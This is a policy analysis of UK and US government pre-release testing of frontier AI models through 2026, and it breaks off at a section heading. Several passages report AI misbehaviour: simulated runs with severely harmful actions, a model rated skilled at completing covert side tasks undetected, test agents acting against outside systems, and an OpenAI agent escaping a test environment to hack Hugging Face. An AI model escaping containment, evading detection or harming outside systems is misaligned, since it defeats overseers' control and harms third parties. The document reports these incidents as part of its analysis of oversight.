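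### What did developers promise at Bletchley?

At an international AI safety summit hosted by the UK at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an agreement between like-minded governments and AI companies to work together on safety testing new models before their release. News reports named the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Sunak said they had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI.

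The government's press release was vaguer. It described a statement in which governments and companies recognized that both had a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment. It did not specify which models AISI would get, how early, or with what access. The government never published the text of an agreement.

People who follow the companies' commitments still disagree about whether the companies ever promised early access. Some think they made at least a verbal promise, since Sunak announced one publicly and they did not correct him. Others suspect that Sunak oversold a summit session on safety testing that produced no specific commitments. An informal verbal agreement with no details seems most likely. If so, a developer that gave AISI nothing would have violated its spirit, but one that shared its main models and held back a specialized one could honestly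 believe it had kept its word.

### From 2024 to the summer of 2026

In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not given AISI early access. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without a British test, and Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without one. Only Google DeepMind, based in London, had allowed anything close to testing before release. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very hard to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did not want companies to have to satisfy every country separately, and considered the American institute Meta's main partner.

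Some companies later denied in private that they had ever promised early access. Those denials are hard to assess because nobody has had to defend them in public, and the companies had not disputed that a promise existed when they commented to Politico.

Access improved quickly after that. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and in December the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1. By mid-2025 AISI was testing both companies' unreleased safeguards by attacking them.

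The 2025 complaint from civil society groups about Google DeepMind depended on what counts as a release. The best-known case was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google opened to the public as an "experimental" model in March 2025, weeks before it published a document describing the safety tests. If an experimental version does not count as a release, a developer can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model before release, even though anyone could already use it. The Bletchley announcement did not define release, so it does not resolve such cases.

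In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their latest models before release. The question's premise was that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of January 14, Narayan (2026) refused to say, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", and added that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

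Security is a good reason to hide what a test found, but a much weaker one to hide that the test took place. The American and British institutes had announced their o1 test, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each described theirs at length. The policy also protects a developer that withholds a model, because ministers will not tell Parliament that it did so.

By July the minister was more forthcoming. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan told Parliament on July 8 that AISI already received recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Narayan was defending the voluntary system, while declining to rule out a testing law, and so had a reason to describe it favorably. AISI may also not have received specialized or minor models, since the statement covered only "core" ones. The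 list did not include xAI or Meta, so AISI probably was not getting their models regularly, though the minister did not say so.

Press reports confuse which Anthropic models AISI tested in this period. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* dates AISI's access to "Claude Mythos 5" to April 2026, when that model "first launched". But the April model was Claude Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 didn't follow until June 9, so ITPro must mean Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive security work and decided against a general release because its abilities had increased so much. It also limited Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners.

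AISI tested Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* covered AISI's results for that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but did not report whether the tests came before release. AISI also tested Mythos 5 in late July, about seven weeks after its release. It probably had access to the model earlier, given what the minister told Parliament on July 8.

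### Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a British test

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it can do. Fable 5.1 went to the general public with extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic rated the pair's cyber abilities the strongest of any model it had released.

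AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving similar American organizations access, according to ITPro. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mythos 5.1, and AISI had tested Astra before its release.

Several outlets called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI, but that can be true only since Anthropic began sharing models with the institute. Politico had reported that Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 without a British test.

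Anthropic did arrange other outside testing. METR (2026), the private American evaluator, had access to Mythos 5.1 through a programming interface for 10 business days, and could see the model's written reasoning. So Anthropic had time for outside testing and was willing to allow some. But METR's work was a poor substitute for AISI's. METR made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic:

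- scores on 212 benchmarks
- answers to a questionnaire
- an interview with one employee

METR ran only a few of its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. AISI would normally have looked at misuse and the strength of the safeguards before launch, while Anthropic could still change them.

AISI would also have had good reason to study how Mythos 5.1 behaves when it acts on its own. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, in a simulation following up on failures by Mythos 5, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1 and about 80% with Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict real behavior. In the system card, Anthropic also rated Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected.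 Independent testers could have checked both findings before release.

Anthropic did not publicly explain why it left AISI out. The closest it came was a statement in its launch announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Anthropic added that it was coordinating with the US government to reach more domestic and foreign partners as quickly as possible. The statement explains who could use Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic did not say that the same limit applied to government testers.

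British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. But in public, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the UK government's work, told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested Astra the week before. In January ministers had refused to name the models AISI had tested, but in September the government named one when that made its testing program look healthy. If it names models only when that helps its image, its statements will make access look better than it is.

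### The White House asks for the first look

On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

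A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. It also claimed priority "because they're American companies", which the official described as its policy for every new frontier model. The security argument has some force. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, the government that sees it first has a head start on fixing its own systems. This justifies the US going first, but it doesn't explain why AISI should get no access before release.

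Anthropic declined to discuss the request with Politico, and OpenAI declined to discuss it with Bloomberg. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, had no immediate comment from either company or the White House. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had lacked access to Anthropic's model.

The request apparently covered the models released that week. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had kept from AISI within a month. Neither company confirmed this. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 mentions external testing but does not name the testers there. In the same summary, Opus 5.5 matches or outperforms Mythos 5.1 on every reported cyber test, so AISI may have missed early access to two models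 very capable at hacking in three weeks.

The Trump administration soon reversed the request, the Telegraph reported on October 11. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and wrote that the administration had reinstated AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters report, described a smaller change, in which American developers could now share models with the UK without coming into conflict with the administration. This narrower description is more likely to be accurate, because the White House could withdraw its request that companies hold models back but had no evident power to promise AISI a model on a company's behalf. Reuters got no immediate response from Trump's representatives,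 OpenAI or Anthropic.

Anthropic, at least, seems to have resumed sharing. On November 9 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes as one underlying model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the new system card, lists a section on AISI's testing in the card's alignment assessment. The contents list of the Mythos 5.1 card has no such section. Anthropic uses these cards mainly to report tests from before release, so AISI probably had the model before November 9. A report from AISI giving the dates and depth of its access would be stronger evidence.

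The table collects what is public about major releases since 2024. It treats Fable and Mythos models with the same weights as one release.

| Model | Released | Did AISI test it before release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | No | Politico |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Yes | Anthropic's announcement |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Yes, jointly with the US | NIST |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Unknown | — |
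| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | May and August 2025 | Yes, at least the safeguards | Anthropic's 2025 account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes, at least the safeguards | OpenAI's 2025 account |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Yes, for less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Yes, according to the question put to the minister | Narayan |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Probably | ITPro, which calls it Mythos 5 |
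| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Tested, but timing unknown | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | Probably | eWeek, on the minister's evidence |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | No for Mythos 5.1; no sign of a separate test of Fable 5.1 | ITPro, Jones |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Yes | Cabinet Office, in ITPro |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | Reportedly not | Kelly |
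| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22, 2026 | Reportedly not | Kelly |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | Probably | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Unknown | — |
| Gemini 4 | 2026 | Unknown | — |
| xAI and Meta models | Various | Unknown | — |

Anthropic and OpenAI released five models between September 1 and September 22, and Astra is the only one that AISI is publicly known to have tested before release. The record before September looks much better, but the "yes" answers in this table cover very different amounts of testing, including both a few days with Sonnet 4.5 and months of work on GPT-5's safeguards.

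### Why did access lapse?

AISI's early access improved for more than two years as models became more dangerous. If growing danger made developers withdraw, access would have worsened from 2023 and 2024 onward. AISI did not get early access to Claude 3, a weak model by 2026 standards, but it apparently did get Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought too capable for general release.

September's events don't fit this explanation well either. OpenAI classed Astra's cyber abilities as "critical" and still let AISI test it. Anthropic's next Mythos model was more capable than Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic again gave AISI access. The models' danger might still have made the tests shorter or less thorough, but this record would not show that.

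A recent accident may have affected Anthropic's decision. During AISI's cyber tests in late July, AI agents took actions against people and systems outside the test, and Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them. Ticong reported that Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. After that, a company might reasonably withhold its next model from the same tester for a few weeks. But one of OpenAI's models had also misbehaved in those tests, and OpenAI still gave AISI access to Astra. Any rift between Anthropic and AISI was brief. In October, AISI (2026) published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and Anthropic published its own.

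Another possibility is that developers do not think their promise covers restricted releases. Mythos 5.1 went only to selected American organizations, so Anthropic could have argued that it had not really been released. Nobody at the company is known to have made that argument, and AISI tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 even though both were also restricted, which weakens the argument. Ticong noted that the US government's review had limited Mythos 5 to selected American organizations too, and asked what had made Mythos 5.1 different.

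The shared weights are another problem for this explanation. Anyone could use Fable 5.1 from September 1, so Anthropic did release the underlying model to the public, and testers could have learned most of what they needed to know about it from either version. The explanation also doesn't account for the White House request, which covered new models in general.

The remaining explanation, that the developers' home government claimed first access, fits the evidence best. The White House official gave this explanation. Anthropic's launch announcement linked wider access to coordination with Washington, and AISI's work reappeared in the first Mythos system card after the reversal. The administration was also already deciding who else could see these models. By July, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval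 for their lists of early partners, although the White House called participation voluntary.

The main difficulty is that AISI had Astra before its release on September 3, which it should not have had if Washington wanted the first look at every new frontier model. There are at least two possible explanations. The US may have finished testing Astra early enough to leave time for the British, in which case OpenAI complied with the policy and AISI still got access before release. Or the White House may have made its request only after Astra's release, in which case Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 for its own reasons, perhaps because it guessed what officials wanted. Butcher wrote that the order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but dated the order only to September, and Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1. Knowing when Anthropic first heard from the White House would help a lot in choosing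 between these explanations.

Evidence from Google DeepMind would help too. It is based in London but belongs to an American company, and the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic as having received the request. If Google DeepMind kept giving AISI its models through September, American pressure on particular companies would be a better explanation than a general loss of interest in British testing.

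G, the expected cost of government action that sharing avoids, is normally a reason to share. Under the home-government explanation, G may have been negative for Anthropic in September 2026, because sharing with AISI could have made action by its own government more likely. American export restrictions had led the company to disable two models for every customer three months earlier. If giving Mythos 5.1 to AISI had raised the chance of another such order by five percentage points, and the order would have cost $2 billion, the expected cost would have been $100 million. AISI's skill at finding flaws might not be worth that much to Anthropic, and the UK had no comparable penalty to threaten.

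AISI can therefore lose access even when a developer wants to share. Its best protection in this case was diplomacy, which worked within 17 days of Politico's report. But the reported reversal only left companies free to share again, and the White House could make the same request before any later release.

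## How voluntary is testing in the United States now?

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. No law backed the request, but the companies apparently complied. American officials have made several other requests of AI companies since 2023, and they applied much less pressure with the earliest ones.

### What companies promised in 2023

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised security testing, partly by independent experts, and said they would share information about risks with governments and others, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Cohere, joined that September. Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris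 Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

None of this gave the government a right to test a model. The companies promised outside red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope", but they could choose the outsiders. They promised only to "work toward" sharing information with the government. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any the industry had released, so a company could avoid it by training a model slightly less powerful than the best one already released. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the same company's previous best. The red-teaming promise also applied only to public releases, not internal models.

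The commitments were voluntary in the plainest sense, since companies could refuse to sign and faced no stated penalty if they did. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action," and officials were already drafting an executive order. But signing would not have exempted a company from that order.

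### Did the companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signers. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, such as "external red-teaming" or "information sharing with government". For each indicator, they searched what the company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave one point if they found enough evidence and none otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (about 76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

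The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eight of the 16 companies got the point for external red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. The table gives the results for the larger developers.

| Company | Overall score | External red-teaming | Red-teaming covers all listed risks | Shares information with government |
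|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | 73% | No | No | No |
| Amazon | 67% | No | No | No |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes | No | No |

A "no" means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. Microsoft, for example, may well have used outside red-teamers without describing their work. The scoring was generous in other ways, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps that met a minimum standard, even when the company was also doing something that worked against the commitment.

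A company could earn the point for government sharing just by signing an agreement, regardless of how many models it then handed over. OpenAI and Anthropic earned it for their 2024 memoranda with the American institute. Membership of the institute's large industry consortium did not count, because the researchers found no sign that companies shared non-public information through it. By the same standard, Google and Microsoft would probably have earned the point in May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with them, but that would still bring the total to only four of the 16 signers.

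Fourteen companies had therefore made the same promise as OpenAI and Anthropic but, by the end of 2024, had shown no public sign of keeping that part of it. The promise alone seems to have done little to produce government testing, and it may not have changed much else either. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed next, but Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them.

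The researchers mainly blamed the design of the commitments. The wording was vague, the same terms applied to companies in very different businesses, and nobody had set up a way to check compliance. They recommended precise commitments suited to each company's role, and public reports on what each company had done.

### From Mythos Preview to the June order

The pressure began to rise in April 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. The government is not known to have asked for this. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations to secure their own software, in a program called Project Glasswing. The company gave up sales, and officials gained a striking example of a developer that considered its own product too dangerous to sell to everyone. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*,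 from the commentary newsletter binarybreakaway (2026), traced the June executive order on AI testing to Anthropic's announcement. The timing fits, although other things were pushing the White House in the same direction.

President Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reported that the White House had already invited leading AI executives to the signing. Trump signed a revised version privately on June 2. Lennett considered the two texts nearly identical and BGR called the new one scaled back, but the revision made one change that mattered a lot to developers, cutting the government's early access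 to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30.

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a testing system. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the agencies had to create classified benchmarks for a model's hacking ability, including a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for working with the developers of such models.

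Because the 30 days come before other trusted partners get the model, the government can be its first outside user, and it has a use for the model beyond testing. The binarybreakaway newsletter described a program in which officials would use new models to scan federal systems and critical infrastructure for weaknesses. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) put the defense of government computer systems at the center of the order. Protecting its own networks gives the government a reason to ask for early access even if it expects the model to pass every test.

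That purpose also limits what the tests cover. The threshold is based on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. Government testers would then have to find the danger through CAISI's separate agreements, which cover more kinds of risk.

As written, the order let developers refuse, and BGR noted that it imposed no new mandatory regulations. Lawyers still expected it to matter. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but said it created substantial machinery, including NSA-run benchmarks and a government-managed review period. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said the framework could become the basis for stronger federal oversight, and advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days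 of government access. That advice suggests developers may not be able to safely ignore a request for access.

### The export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Later that month, the Commerce Department's export restrictions led Anthropic to disable both models for every customer. Such restrictions formally limit only what foreigners can receive, but a company that can't reliably tell which of its online users are foreign may have to switch off its model for everyone.

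The restrictions were compulsory. They mattered for testing because Anthropic reportedly offered the government wider early access, among other things, before the department lifted them. If that is right, it is the clearest known case of a developer agreeing to share more under pressure. The company would have had an urgent commercial reason to offer access, whatever it thought of the value of the tests.

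What officials wanted is less clear. They may have demanded access, or Anthropic may have volunteered it as the easiest concession it could make. The department may also have lifted the restrictions for some other reason. Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration since February over military use of its models, so a developer on better terms with Washington could have expected gentler treatment.

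Other developers would still have noticed what happened to Anthropic's models. In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the administration asked it to. Officials are not known to have threatened OpenAI, but Anthropic's experience would probably have put enough pressure on it without a threat.

### Who approves the first users?

The White House denied approving releases, but The Next Web reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early partners.

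Both accounts could be literally true, because a government can decide who sees a model during a preview without deciding whether the developer may later sell it to the public. That distinction is real for most models, since the preview lasts a few weeks and general release follows. It nearly disappears for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had planned to offer only to trusted partners, so whoever approved the list of partners was in effect approving the release.

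Nobody announced what would happen to a developer that ignored the government's view of its list. But the export restrictions had already shown what the Commerce Department could do, so the request carried a possible penalty even if no official ever mentioned one.

### The unpublished August framework

The 60-day deadline for the administration's testing framework fell on Saturday, August 1, and on Monday a White House official said the details were final, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had said that one of its agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

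OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and the company's upcoming models, and officials invited Anthropic to a meeting the day after the announcement. The official who spoke to Rozen did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report results.

CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of September 10, so the public can't read it to find out what would happen if a developer refused testing or how strongly the government asks for it. The developers may know, since they have met the people who run the tests.

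Officials have a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on published test questions. They have a much weaker case for withholding the procedural rules, such as how long a test may last and what a developer risks by declining it. Without seeing those rules, outsiders cannot judge whether the framework is as voluntary as the White House claims.

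### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls worked, and to set up board committees to review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The controls were meant partly to stop models from hacking into other systems, as OpenAI's agent had done.

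Under the accord, companies monitor themselves with help from an auditor they hire, and none of the reported steps involves giving a model to government evaluators. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump explained this preference by saying it was "very hard" for someone from outside to get into such complex models. That position is odd because the government's own evaluators, who work outside the companies, had by then spent two years testing their models.

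The industry wrote much of the text. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to news reports collected in *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support, and administration officials helped with the wording. The final one-page text had no penalties or timetable. Rugaber and colleagues noted that some of the companies had already adopted some of its measures or promised to.

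Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it and described it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposed and Congress could not agree on. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the terms were to press ahead, project optimism "and police yourselves". The accord itself, however, allowed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

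Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to the text. Neither company is known to have suffered for it. This is the closest thing to a direct test of what happens when a company refuses, and so far the consequences seem very small. But Microsoft had already agreed to let CAISI test its models, so officials had less reason to object.

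The accord and the testing agreements have different members. The table compares them with the 2023 commitments.

| Company | 2023 commitments | Announced agreement with CAISI | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | None announced | Yes |
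| Nvidia | Yes | None announced | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | None announced | No |

The most important gap in voluntary testing is Meta, a major developer with no publicly announced agreement to let CAISI test its models. Its chief executive drafted the accord, so a company can take a leading part in the administration's AI safety policy without promising the government early access to its models.

### The December deadlines

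On December 3 the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. They agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, according to a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

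The wording on board reviews is less strict. Each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee met in March would not clearly have broken its commitment. The White House also set no deadline for the auditors to finish any work. The published deadlines do not require companies to report incidents to the government or to submit models for testing.

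The deadlines are an improvement on 2023 by the standards Wang and colleagues recommended. Outsiders will be able to check in January whether a company has named an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge its "minimum internal standards", which the company sets itself and need not publish. The terms are also the same for Nvidia, whose main business is chips, as for OpenAI and Anthropic.

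The accord is still voluntary, in that nobody can enforce the promise the companies made. The promise could become enforceable if Congress wrote the steps into law, or if a company repeated it in a contract or in a document that investors rely on.

### Did danger or pressure increase sharing?

By late 2026 American developers had agreed to more government testing than in 2023, and the models were far more dangerous. One explanation is that the danger made officials and developers take testing more seriously, and that both wanted the same thing. Mythos Preview came in April, followed by three more CAISI agreements in May and the executive order in June. The hacking incidents became public in late July, and the government finished its tests within days. The accord followed a summer of such incidents.

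Another explanation is that developers lost much of their freedom to refuse. The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the government could take a product off the market, and the reports about partner lists suggest that officials then used their influence routinely.

These explanations overlap, since officials applied pressure because the models were dangerous. They differ over whether developers would have shared as much without it. The record up to 2025 suggests some would. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers deep access in 2025, before the conflicts of 2026, and Anthropic limited Mythos Preview on its own initiative. The day before the accord, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, Rugaber and colleagues reported.

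The pattern of sharing in 2026 fits government pressure better than concern about danger alone. AISI apparently lost early access to several models in September, when the US government asked companies to hold them back, and regained at least some of it after the government reversed its position. If danger alone had made developers more willing to share, they should have shared more with every competent tester. The new tests also concentrated on hacking, the danger that most directly threatened the government's own systems, though models were becoming more capable in biology too.

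Concern about danger has also not always slowed developers down. Months before the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about the security of its models, according to a New York Times report that Duball summarized. Executives had called for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks.

Penalizing one company can make others more willing to share their models for testing. In the invented example used earlier, a full test of the more dangerous model left a developer $50 million worse off. That assumed sharing cut the chance of a government order costing the developer $2 billion by eight percentage points, which made G, the expected saving from avoiding government action, $160 million. If the developer comes to think that sharing cuts the chance by 10.5 points, G rises to $210 million and a full test breaks even. A company that had just watched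 the Commerce Department shut down a rival's two best models might easily change its estimate by that much.

But by the same numbers, pressure is better at getting developers to take part than at getting them to allow thorough tests. A shallow test costs the developer far less and wins almost as much goodwill. A full test would become the better choice only if G were at least $170 million higher for it than for a shallow one. If officials were using the threat of an order that would cost the developer $2 billion, they would have to make that order 8.5 percentage points more likely after a shallow test than after a full one. CAISI's evaluators could tell them which tests were shallow. It is much more doubtful that the officials who control export rules would punish a company for allowing four days of testing instead of fifteen, especially if it had just signed a presidential accord.

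Through 2025, companies shared mostly by choice. From June 2026 onward, pressure probably explains a growing part of the sharing, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the most dangerous models and the most to lose from an order. Pressure seems to have affected Microsoft and Amazon much less, as they could decline the accord in front of the president.

### Can it outlast an administration?

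Government testing has already lasted through one change of president. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but it kept the testing center under a new name, and the companies' 2023 commitments remained in place, as Wang and colleagues point out. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with the center throughout 2025. An agreement between an agency and a company doesn't lapse when a new president takes office, and the people who do the testing may stay.

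The purpose of testing changed as the center turned toward national security, and the center later stopped publishing reports on American models. A developer could keep the same agreement throughout and end up with a different kind of test.

The administration's attitude has also shifted within a single term. Trump rejected the May order hours before he was due to sign it, then signed a similar one 12 days later. The White House told companies to withhold models from the UK, then reversed that instruction within weeks. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, less than four months after his Commerce Department had forced two leading models off the market. Developers deciding how much to share next year therefore have little basis for predicting what officials will want by then.

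Some parts of the system should last longer than others. The NSA's benchmarks belong to a permanent agency that has its own reasons to learn what new models can do to computer networks. Developers will have auditors, internal teams and staff who know how to prepare a model for outside testing, which makes sharing models easier under any president. The fear of losing a product to a sudden order is much less durable, because it depends on who runs the Commerce Department and what they care about. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed replacing that threat with a law that would require outside testing.

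Without such a law, a president who lost interest could let testing lapse without revoking the order or canceling any agreement. Officials could stop asking for models early and stop reacting when a developer sent one late, and under the current secrecy the public might not find out for years.

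## Can government evaluators do their part?

A developer's willingness to share a model matters only if the government can test it properly. Evaluators have to finish before the launch, find problems the developer missed, protect the model from theft, and produce results that developers and the public believe. The American and British bodies differ on all four, and also in their funding.

### Money and staff

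CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's 2026 funding at nearer $15 million, including part of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, and AISI's at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply $80–90 million a year for AISI. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported a much larger figure for AISI, £360 million (about $480 million), which probably covers several years.

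AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. Transformer reported that this was more than three times CAISI's staff, so CAISI probably had about 30. If each employee costs $300,000 in pay, benefits and overhead, 30 would cost $9 million, leaving very little for computing.

CAISI's staff is small for its workload. Anthropic and OpenAI released five models in three weeks of September. If 20 of CAISI's employees were evaluators and worked on nothing else, each model would have had a team of four to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and the strength of the safeguards. But CAISI also tests Chinese models and writes technical guidance.

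CAISI may get more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration was asking Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for the next fiscal year, while cutting NIST's regular budget by 28%. At $28 million, CAISI would have about a third of AISI's funding. A House bill would allow it $20 million, and a broader draft would allow $100 million, but nobody had formally introduced that draft by July. The think tank IFP argued that the US could give CAISI the capacity it needs for the price of one F-35A fighter jet.

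### Speed and skill

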